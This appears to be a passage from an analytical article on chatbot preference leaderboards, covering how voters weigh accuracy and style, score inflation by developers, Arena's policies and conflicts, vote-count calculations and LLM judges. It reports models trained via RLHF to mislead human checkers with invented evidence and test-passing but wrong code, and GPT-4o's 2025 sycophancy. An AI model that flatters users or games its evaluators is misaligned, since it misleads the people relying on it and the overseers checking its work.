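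A model that makes no checkable claims can never lose on accuracy. If only the other model makes such claims, Arena records a tie when they are true on the whole and a loss for that model when they are false. If neither model makes any, Arena leaves the comparison out of the accuracy calculation. A model that correctly answers "6 p.m." to a time-zone question therefore gets no more credit for accuracy than one that tells the user to look up the time difference.

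Arena relies on voters to penalize evasive answers. That should work when an answer is useless, since votes have three-quarters of the weight, but it may work less well when an answer is pleasant, long and vague.

### How much accuracy counts in a vote

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates how people vote when one answer is more accurate than the other, which a weak link between accuracy and popularity across models doesn't show. The study uses 128,317 English-language Arena comparisons made in 2024 and 2025. GLM 5.2, a language model, scored the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 10.

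When the two scores differed, the more accurate answer won 58% of the time and the less accurate one won 42%, counting ties as half a win and leaving out "both are bad" votes. When the scores fell into different groups (low 0–3, middle 4–6, high 7–10), the more accurate answer won 64% of the time.

The answers in these comparisons also differed in style and came from different models. To separate the effects, the researchers used a model much like the one behind style control, with a term for accuracy:

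D = (S_A − S_B) + (style_A − style_B) − (L_A − L_B)

S covers lasting differences between the models that wrote the answers, and L is the cost of inaccuracy, which is zero for a score of 10 and grows as the score falls. D converts to a win rate in the same way as a gap between two Bradley-Terry strengths. The estimated costs imply these win rates for a perfect answer over a less accurate one from the same model in the same style:

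| Score of the less accurate answer | Win rate of the perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 9 | 53% |
| 7 | 57% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 1 | 95% |

Voters nearly always reject an answer that is entirely wrong, but an answer with a small error loses only slightly more often than it wins. Accuracy had a larger effect overall than any style feature, but a difference in length could outweigh a modest error. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time, so a longer answer that scored 7 for accuracy would narrowly beat a perfect one.

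How much accuracy mattered also depended on the prompt and the voter. It mattered less for prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tended to win. The researchers estimate that 16% of voters gave accuracy no weight, but a version of their statistical model in which 10% mildly preferred less accurate answers fitted the data equally well. Some of this variation may also arise because the same person cares about accuracy in one conversation and not in another.

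Mistakes by the accuracy judge, GLM 5.2, probably make voters look more careless than they are. If GLM wrongly marks down a correct answer and people vote for it, the data will show them choosing the less accurate answer. When Fradkin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore a sample, it put 81% of answers in the same group as GLM did, but agreed on only 46% of those in the middle group.

The study also helps explain why Arena found a weak link between models' accuracy and their popularity. Differences between models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores, and the rest was variation among answers from the same model. Among ten leading models from 2024 and 2025, 82% of answers scored 7 or higher, where extra accuracy wins few votes, but a model's style can help or hurt it in nearly every comparison.

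### Citations that don't support the claim

Models that search the web can cite their sources, which should make it easier for voters to check an answer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) studied whether votes reflect the quality of those citations. Between March and May 2025, it collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, from 11,650 users in 136 countries.

Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons to check that users weren't voting at random. With ties excluded, the experts agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The margin of error is at least ±9 percentage points. The researchers don't treat the remaining 32% as mistakes, because only the user knows what the prompt was meant to achieve.

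They then added citations to a regression like the one used for style control. On the regression's normalised scale, a one-unit lead in the number of citations raised an answer's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 55%, and a one-unit lead in length raised it to 58%. Answers that cited technical sites, blogs or social media did slightly better, while those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too slow to include recent news.

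For about 800 conversations, a language model also compared each claim with the page cited for it and labelled the page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim.

| Type of citation | Coefficient | Chance of winning an even contest with one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |
| Contradicts the claim | Not significant | – |

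Irrelevant citations were associated with votes almost as strongly as supporting ones. Most voters probably didn't open the links, or didn't read far enough to notice the difference. The answers they chose may still have been true, since a claim can be true even if its citation is useless. Some of the irrelevant pages were on a related subject, but the model had claimed more than they supported. These results are only correlations, and voters may have preferred answers with many citations because those answers were more thorough.

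Miroyan and colleagues also tested ten of the search models on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-4o mini got 91.2% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6%, but GPT-4o mini won only 29% of its votes while Gemini won 67%. Voters may still have cared about accuracy, because only 19% of the prompts on the site asked for a simple fact. The rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations or creative writing, where two equally accurate models can differ a lot in usefulness.

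### Why people miss errors

Several experiments from 2023 and 2024 tested what makes a wrong answer convincing.

**It looks like an expert's answer.** Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

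The copies had learned ChatGPT's style without much of its knowledge. On tests of factual knowledge, coding and general academic subjects, they did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. When asked to compare two machine-learning methods, one copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but got the content completely wrong.

The 70% is less impressive because it includes ties. Two identical models would reach it if raters called 40% of comparisons a tie. The tests used questions that weren't among the 255 prompts, so some of the copies' answers to those prompts may have been as good as the raters thought. Even so, before running the tests, the researchers themselves were surprised by how good the copies seemed.

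**The wrong answer sounds confident.** In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or with authority. Crowd workers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves.

| Instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
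|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowd found the fewest. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each instruction, so their percentages are rough, but the gap between the two counts for assertive answers is too large for that to explain. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

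Assertiveness also correlated with higher quality ratings, at 0.68. In the newer Arena data, confidence seems to have much less effect on votes once accuracy, the model and other style features are equal. Fradkin and colleagues found that tentative wording lowered an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 47%, and assertive wording didn't raise it.

**It gives more detail.** For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited the answers by hand. Some versions had factual errors, some had bad grammar or spelling, and some were about 50 words long instead of 100. One answer with major errors advised people under stress to drink ten cups of coffee a day and try "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

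The researchers turned 5,280 comparisons by 377 crowd workers, and 200 by 20 better-educated annotators whom they called experts, into Elo ratings.

| Answer | Crowd workers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1,029 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1,025 | 892 |

The crowd's ratings imply that a long answer with several major errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time, while the experts' ratings imply that the short correct one would win 69% of the time. At equal length, the crowd preferred the correct answer, but only 59% of the time. Some workers may have barely read the answers, since random clicking also brings ratings closer together.

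Arena's voters seem more discerning. The estimates from Fradkin and colleagues imply that a perfect answer would still beat an answer scored 3 about 71% of the time, even if the perfect answer were one standard deviation shorter. This comparison is rough because the two studies measure length and errors differently.

**Training may have taught the model to persuade.** In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on human preferences, makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs.

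Thirty-five people experienced in reading and answering questions judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it. Unlike Arena's voters, both groups judged one answer at a time as right or wrong. After the models were trained, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers, though the answers were hardly more often correct. The table shows how often the judges approved wrong answers.

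| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, from judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, from Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, from passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests the students tried.

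In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original study's code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The study's participants did approve many wrong answers, but the experiments are not good evidence that ordinary preference training made those answers more misleading. Rewarding approval can still cause other problems, such as GPT-4o's flattery in 2025.

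### Helping raters catch errors

Using expert raters doesn't fully solve the problem, because they miss errors too. The experts in Wu and Aji's study had master's degrees from English-speaking countries, and the questions needed no specialist knowledge. Even so, their ratings imply that they would choose the long answer with major errors over the short correct one 31% of the time.

More time would probably help raters, because many don't have enough to read everything. The passages that Wen and colleagues used averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words). At 250 words a minute, reading one takes about 15 minutes, five times as long as the raters had. Wu and Aji made crowd workers wait 20 seconds before voting, but reading two 100-word answers at that speed takes nearly 50 seconds.

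Pay matters for the same reason. Hosking and colleagues asked crowd workers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia and paid them £0.60 for each pair of answers. The workers' median pay across the experiments was more than £13 an hour, which suggests a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. An organiser who wants careful checking should pay by the hour or set a realistic minimum time.

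Sources help only if raters use them. Search Arena's voters had links, and Wen's raters had the passage beside the answer. Showing raters the few sentences that bear on each claim would be better. The organiser should choose those sentences, because a model can make them up. In one of Wen's examples, statistics that the model had invented convinced a rater. An automated checker like Arena's could find the passages and flag doubtful claims, and a person could then decide whether each error matters.

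Asking raters separately how accurate an answer is and how much they like it keeps a pleasant tone from hiding a factual error in the results, but doesn't necessarily help them find the error. When Wu and Aji asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language, GPT-4 judged accuracy better, but crowd workers did not improve significantly. Hosking's team found that people who had first checked for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. So asking about errors first can make people give more weight to the ones they notice.

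People also find it hard to judge an answer's accuracy separately from its other qualities. When Hosking's team showed crowd workers an answer to a different prompt, the workers rated it as less factual, though its facts were no worse. Having one group judge accuracy and another say which answer they prefer would reduce this problem.

An organiser can find out how many errors raters miss by planting some in the answers. Suppose raters catch 30 of 100 planted errors and report errors in 6% of ordinary answers. If the real errors are about as hard to spot and the raters raise no false alarms, about 20% of the ordinary answers contain one. The planted errors should include the kinds that matter most for the task, such as wrong doses in medical answers.

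A rater comparing the notes to Tokyo could first look up the time difference and mark which note has the right time, then say which one they would rather send. If most raters chose the short note for accuracy and the long one for everything else, the developer would know to fix the time in the long note and keep its agenda.

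## What happens when developers aim for votes

The developer whose model wrote the long note to Tokyo could win more votes by training the model to get the time right. But if most voters never check the time, training it to write a neater agenda might win just as many. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

A developer can raise a model's vote-based score without making the model more useful. They can test many versions and publish the best result, train for voters' tastes, or interfere with the votes.

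### Publishing the best of many

Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants of a model and tests each until its score has a standard error of 10 points, which takes roughly 1,000 votes. Some will score too high by luck and others too low. If the developer publishes only the highest score, the expected error is

expected excess = standard error × E(N)

where E(N) is the expected value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal curve. For ten draws it is 1.54, so the published score will look about 15 points too good.

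| Equal variants tested | Expected excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

A fifteen-point difference barely changes how often a model wins, but it is twice the lead the top model on Arena's text board had in November 2026.

New votes correct the error. If the site scores the chosen variant only on votes cast after the choice, the expected excess is zero. If it combines 1,000 old votes with 1,000 new ones, about eight points of the excess remain, and if it combines them with 9,000 new ones, less than two points remain.

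Real variants also differ in quality. If the true scores of the ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner's measured score will be about 34 points above the average variant's. Four-fifths of that lead reflects voters' real preference for the variant, and the rest, about seven points, is luck. Much of the argument about private testing on Arena arises because one side is discussing the whole lead and the other only the part due to luck.

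### The Leaderboard Illusion and Arena's reply

In April 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. They examined 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They acknowledge this and say they began investigating after one of those models seemed to appear less often than its proprietary rivals. Arena published a reply disputing several of the claims and accepting some of the recommendations.

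**Large companies tested many variants privately.** Between January and March 2025, before Meta released its Llama 4 models, the researchers found 27 private Meta variants on the main board, or 43 including the board for image questions. Google had ten on the main board, the startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. The researchers inferred who owned each variant from its responses about itself, so they may have misattributed some. They also note that another company might have had the most variants in a different three-month period.

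The researchers described this as an unstated policy for preferred companies. Arena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large labs submitted more because they built more. Arena had also tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as it had for labs such as OpenAI or xAI.

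Arena didn't contest the number of variants Meta tested. The remaining disagreement is about whether smaller developers knew they could also test several. Arena promised to state explicitly in its policy that everyone may do so, which suggests that the old wording was unclear.

**Choosing among variants inflates scores.** The researchers simulated a developer that publishes the best of many variants. Their paper gives conflicting results. A summary reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text reports about 50 points for 20. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the width of the bell curve from which the simulation drew scores, and that this width determined the size of the gain.

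Arena's technical response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes Arena's own simulation, which used identical models and real Arena data. After 3,000 votes, the best of 50 models was overrated by only about 11 points. The formula above gives about 12 points, based on a standard error of about five points for 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, with 30% of the votes being ties.

The researchers also tried it on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. As Arena pointed out, the confidence intervals (roughly 20 points either way) overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer who can choose which score to publish still benefits from that noise. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap slightly bigger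 than its margin of error of roughly 34 points, so some of it is probably real.

Arena seems to be right that luck adds little once a model has thousands of votes. Its argument that part of a benchmark's job is to help a developer find its best model is harder to accept if developers get different numbers of attempts. In another of the researchers' simulations, a developer with weaker models on average overtook a stronger rival because it could pick the best of several variants, while the rival submitted only one.

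**A few companies received most of the data.** Each comparison gives a developer a prompt from a real user. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. They put the combined share of the 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, at 29.7%, and that of the 41 fully open-source models at 8.9%.

Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% and that the researchers had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The researchers' two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure, so the dispute was mostly about which models to call open.

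Neither side disputes that the largest companies get a lot of data. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. This also gives the leading companies more data for their next model. Private testing brings in still more. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Developers that run their own models can keep every prompt those models receive, but developers whose models run on another company's servers often had to ask Arena for the data and could get only 20% of it.

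The researchers found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models in comparisons, often without saying so, as its code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and 88–89% of the open ones.

Retiring a model can distort a ranking if the mix of prompts changes afterwards. Russian prompts, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would keep a score based mostly on other languages. In a simulation of 2,000 comparisons among four models, with a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking of all four.

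The simulated models had very uneven skills, with one beating another 90% of the time on one task and 20% on the other. The result demonstrates a risk but doesn't measure how far off Arena's own rankings were. In its reply, Arena didn't dispute the number of inactive models, and it promised to mark retired models clearly.

**Training on Arena data raises scores.** The researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only how much of the training data came from Arena. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

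| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is a relative gain of 112% and would equal about 200 points on the Arena scale. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the gains were specific to Arena. MMLU is a limited check on that conclusion, because a chatbot can get better at explaining or following instructions without knowing more facts.

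Arena replied that an LLM judge had made every decision, so the experiment showed nothing about human votes. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings closely matched Arena's, but that match can weaken once developers train a model for the test. Putting all three copies on Arena and collecting votes would settle whether the result holds for human voters.

Some of the benefit may come from seeing the questions in advance. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Arena's limit on votes from the most repeated prompts reduces this advantage, but developers can still learn which kinds of questions to expect.

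### Training for voters' tastes

Arena's organisers don't see learning from voters as cheating. In comments reported by The Decoder, they called it "a positive thing" if testing and data help models suit millions of people's preferences. That is reasonable if people vote for what helps them. Arena's voters nearly always reject an answer that is entirely wrong, so *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes too far when it concludes from the Singh study that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users. But accuracy decides few votes between two mostly correct answers, so a developer can still gain a lot from style.

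Meta's Llama 4 Maverick became the best-known example in April 2025. According to Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)*, it beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the site. But the version that earned the score, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", wasn't the one Meta had released for download.

Arena said in a public statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human preferences. The model's name included the word "Experimental", but readers couldn't tell from it what the experiment was. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the downloadable version to the site and said it would tighten its policies.

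Collecting new votes would not have solved this problem, because voters did prefer the experimental model and would probably have continued to. The score was misleading because readers took it to describe a different model. There is also some evidence that the experimental model's style helped, since the model fell in the rankings when Chen and colleagues adjusted the scores for style and tone.

Later that month, OpenAI had a similar problem outside Arena. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it had become absurdly flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

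In a second, more detailed account, OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* summarizes the episode and explains that the new reward also weakened the influence of the other rewards.

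OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings of single answers in training this update, not side-by-side votes. But it normally checked side-by-side preferences, among other things, when it tried an update on a small number of users before launch. The user results for this update were favourable and persuaded OpenAI to go ahead, even though some of its own testers said the model seemed slightly "off". Nobody had asked those testers to look for sycophancy.

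A vote on a single answer can't capture problems that appear later. People may enjoy a compliment in one answer but tire of it by the twentieth, or be glad to hear that a business plan is brilliant and find out months later that it wasn't. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but that takes more time to measure. A quicker precaution is to test for flattery directly, for instance by giving the model bad plans and checking whether it praises them, and to hold back the release if it does, even if the model did well in user trials.

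### Interfering with the votes

Dishonest votes can change a close ranking without any change to the models. Suppose a model has 5,000 wins and 5,000 losses against equally strong opponents. Adding 200 dishonest wins would raise its score by about seven points, enough to erase the top model's lead. A model with 1,000 votes would need about 20 for the same gain. Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested the threat in a simulated version of Arena and estimated that changing the rankings would take roughly a thousand votes.

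Arena filters out suspicious votes, detects bots automatically, and limits the number of votes from each network address. These defences make an attack slower and more expensive, but none can identify every dishonest vote.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* points to a risk in Arena's own procedures. Arena tells developers when it starts testing their unreleased models and which code names it is using, so people at those companies know which names to look for. The researchers didn't investigate whether anyone had taken advantage of this, and outsiders have little chance of finding out without Arena's complete voting records.

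### The current rules for unreleased models

Arena has changed its rules on provisional scores since 2025. It first promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Since 18 September 2025, according to its changelog, it has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The Arena policy of 30 April 2026 keeps this rule but doesn't set a number of votes.

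The policy also covers developers who want a score on the leaderboard before a model is available elsewhere. They must:

- confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they intend to release
- commit publicly to releasing it within two weeks of the score
- give Arena access to it for at least 30 days

If the released model differs from the one tested, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can retest it. This directly addresses the Llama 4 problem, as long as Arena notices the difference. The preliminary label addresses scores that are high by luck, provided readers pay attention to it and Arena waits for enough votes.

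The policy meets only some of the demands that Singh and colleagues made.

| What the researchers recommended | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Developers receive the results of anonymous tests privately and can withdraw a model early |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers can test several variants, with no fixed limit |
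| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such requirement |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with more for new or leading ones |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

A developer can therefore still test 20 variants and release the one voters like best. New votes will remove the part of its score that came from luck, but not the part that comes from suiting Arena's voters unusually well. Arena also gives developers the conversations from these tests to help them improve their models, so private testing remains a source of training data.

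Publishing how many variants each released model was chosen from would be useful because readers could treat the best of 20 more cautiously than a single attempt. It wouldn't reveal much about a company's plans.

### Can Arena be neutral about its customers?

Arena now sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a service for AI labs, other businesses and developers that analyses how models perform with Arena's users. Constantin reports that annualised revenue from the service grew from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so this revenue is less predictable than subscription income.

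Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round.

The main argument that this doesn't threaten the rankings is that selling them would hurt Arena's own business. Labs pay because customers and journalists trust the leaderboard, and one proven case of a bought rank could destroy that trust. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), a summary of an interview with Angelopoulos, describes independence from the labs as the company's core protection against competitors. It also presents Arena's tens of millions of votes as a structural barrier to overfitting, or fitting a model too closely to one test. The Singh study gives reason to doubt that barrier, because having many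 votes doesn't stop developers from learning what voters like.

Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, a piece of investor research, makes the opposing case that people could doubt Arena's scores even if the method is sound, because the same labs pay for private tests and compete on the public board. Sacra doesn't allege that anyone has bought a rank. Arena has run more than 300 pre-release tests alongside its rankings of over 400 public models.

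When LMArena announced its January funding, it said that labs needed "actionable feedback on how to improve their models". A lab that buys a detailed analysis of why voters rejected its answers can use it to win more votes next time. Labs that could afford the analysis would have an advantage even if everyone's votes counted equally and the scores were calculated correctly.

Arena also makes decisions that affect its customers, such as which style features to adjust for, how often to show each model and when to retire one. A company that depends on a few large labs for income may find it harder to make choices they dislike, even if no lab asks for a favour.

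Outside checks help with some of this. Anyone can recalculate scores with Arena's free ranking software, but only from the fraction of votes that Arena releases. In January 2026, Arena reported 50 million new votes since the previous May and about 145,000 publicly released comparisons. An independent auditor with access to all the votes could check for favouritism without making users' conversations public. Arena could also name its paying customers next to their models, just as journals disclose authors' financial interests.

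## What human votes cost and what can replace them

Human votes are cheap when one model is clearly better and expensive when two models are close.

### How many votes a study needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people prefer a new model to the old one. If people have no preference, the new model should win about half of the decisive votes, meaning those that pick a winner. The study needs enough of these votes to tell a real lead from luck. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does, which they call 80% power. The number of decisive votes needed is then

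n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

Here p is the win rate the study is designed to distinguish from 50%. The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% significance level, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power.

| True win rate | Lead in rating points | Decisive votes needed | All votes needed if 30% are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 190 | 280 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 | 1,100 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 7,000 |
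| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | 28,000 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. Raising the power to 90% requires about a third more votes. Large differences need few votes even at that power. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether models favour their own medical answers, calculated that it needed about 114 observations to tell 65% from 50% at 90% power.

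The leading chatbots are much closer than that. On 22 November 2026, first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard were 34 points apart, so telling those two models apart would take about 820 decisive votes. First and second place were seven points apart, which raises the number to 19,600. On software and IT prompts, the top two models were one point apart, and telling them apart would take about 950,000 votes. A leaderboard can also use each model's votes against other opponents, but adding votes reduces its uncertainty just as slowly. Few buyers should care about a one-point lead, since the better model would win only about 501 of every 1,000 comparisons.

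Lee (2026) found in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that close contests are common outside the top ranks too. Among Arena model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, 17.6% had win rates between 40% and 60%. On a site for comparing code, the share was 41%, even though voters could see the programs run.

Lee suggests collecting 30 to 100 decisive votes as a pilot and using the result to estimate how many more the study needs. In the paper's example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies a full study of about 730 votes at 90% power. But that result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 42% to 70%. If the true rate is 70%, fewer than 70 votes would be enough, while at 50% there is no lead to detect, however many votes are collected. It's safer to choose in advance the lead that would change the decision and collect enough votes to detect it.

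Lee also proves that if one model's advantage is spread thinly over all kinds of prompt, no way of dividing votes among the prompts will help much. Lee argues that a curated set of prompts does help, because results vary less from prompt to prompt. But in the paper's own data, a model pair among the closest tenth needed at least 1,175 votes on MT-bench, which is curated, compared with 395 on Arena. The two datasets compare different models, so these figures don't settle whether curation helps.

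### Several raters on each pair

Asking three people to judge each pair of answers triples the number of votes but not the amount of information, because people who read the same answers tend to agree. If the correlation between their votes is 0.4, the study needs 1.8 times as many votes as one with a single vote per pair. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% would then take about 1,400 decisive votes on 470 pairs, instead of 780 votes on 780 pairs.

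An organiser who only wants a win rate should collect one vote on each of many prompts. Having several people rate the same pair helps measure agreement, catch mistakes or produce reliable training data. NVIDIA had at least three annotators judge each of its 40,476 pairs, which required at least 121,000 sets of judgements.

### What raters cost

Hosking's crowd workers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, which typically took them less than three minutes. The Berkeley students took three to five minutes. Balepur's $4,000 comes to about 40 cents for each comparison or test of a plan.

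The table applies these figures to the studies above, with one rater per pair and 30% ties. The specialists take four minutes per vote and are assumed to earn £50 an hour.

| Win rate to tell from 50% | Votes | Crowd workers at £0.60 | Specialists' time | Specialists' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,100 | £660 | 73 hours | £3,700 |
| 52% | 7,000 | £4,200 | 467 hours | £23,300 |
| 51% | 28,000 | £16,800 | 1,867 hours | £93,300 |

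With three raters on each pair, the crowd study in the first row would cost about £1,200. These totals exclude recruitment fees, training, written guidelines and discarded votes.

### Paying with free access to models

Instead of paying voters, public sites let them use the models for free. In September 2024, Frick, Li and colleagues used Arena to compare 12 models, nine of them versions of the same Llama model (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024). Visitors cast 12,190 votes in six days. The best two of the nine versions were seven points apart, but the confidence intervals were about ten points either way, too wide to separate them.

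Votes from unpaid users still cost money because someone has to pay for the models' answers. In November 2026, the median task on Arena's text board cost 5 cents with the top-ranked model and 24 cents with Claude Fable 5.2. With eight or nine conversations for every vote, and two 5-cent answers in each conversation, a vote would cost about 85 cents, close to what Hosking's team paid. With one-cent answers, it would cost about 17 cents. The real figure is uncertain because many conversations involve only one model and some are about images or video. Arena sells evaluations to AI labs, which helps explain how it can offer free access to the models.

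The organiser of a public voting site can't order 1,000 votes on Portuguese insurance letters or require voters to have handled insurance claims. If few visitors bring such prompts, the organiser has to wait for more or pay raters. A company that wants to know whether its customers prefer a new model may learn more from 1,100 paid votes on those customers' questions than from a million public votes on other people's questions.

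### Models as judges

An LLM judge reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, so it can replace a human rater while the rest of the study stays the same. The method became popular in 2023 with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues. Soumik cites the paper's best-known result, that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. That test covered six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many of the choices were easy.

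LLM judges agree with human votes less often when the models being compared are more alike. Frick and colleagues tested judges on 16,038 Arena comparisons among 20 strong models. GPT-4o matched 68% of the votes that picked a winner, compared with 50% for guessing, yet its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking. A judge can be wrong about many individual pairs and still rank models well if most of its errors cancel out.

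People don't agree perfectly either, which limits how closely any judge can match them. Casu and colleagues compared six judges with their five annotators. After correction for chance, the best judge's agreement with the annotators was 0.32, and the annotators' average agreement with one another was 0.34. At least on these 120 pairs, that judge could replace one annotator about as well as another annotator could. The other five judges scored 0.21 to 0.30.

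LLM judges are attractive mainly because they are cheap. In Soumik's tests on 400 MT-bench comparisons, the best method had the judge score each answer on five criteria, explain its reasoning and repeat the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. Conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human verdict 71% of the time at about $0.001 per comparison, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 69.5% of the time at about $0.015. At Flash's price, the 28,000 judgements in the last row of the table would cost about $28.

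### How judges' tastes differ from people's

Soumik also gave the judges pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths or formats. Each score below is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer or Markdown version minus the share where it chose the shorter or plainer one, so zero means no preference.

| Judge | Preference for longer | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
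| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The people in Soumik's small test had at most a slight preference for Markdown. On this scale, the careful raters in Bharadwaj's padding experiment would score about −0.33 for length, though they and the model judges read different answers. Llama and the Gemini models therefore seem to favor padding more than careful human readers do, while Claude is closer to the human readers. All five judges did favor length that added content, choosing the complete answer at least 88% of the time when the shorter one was an incomplete copy of it.

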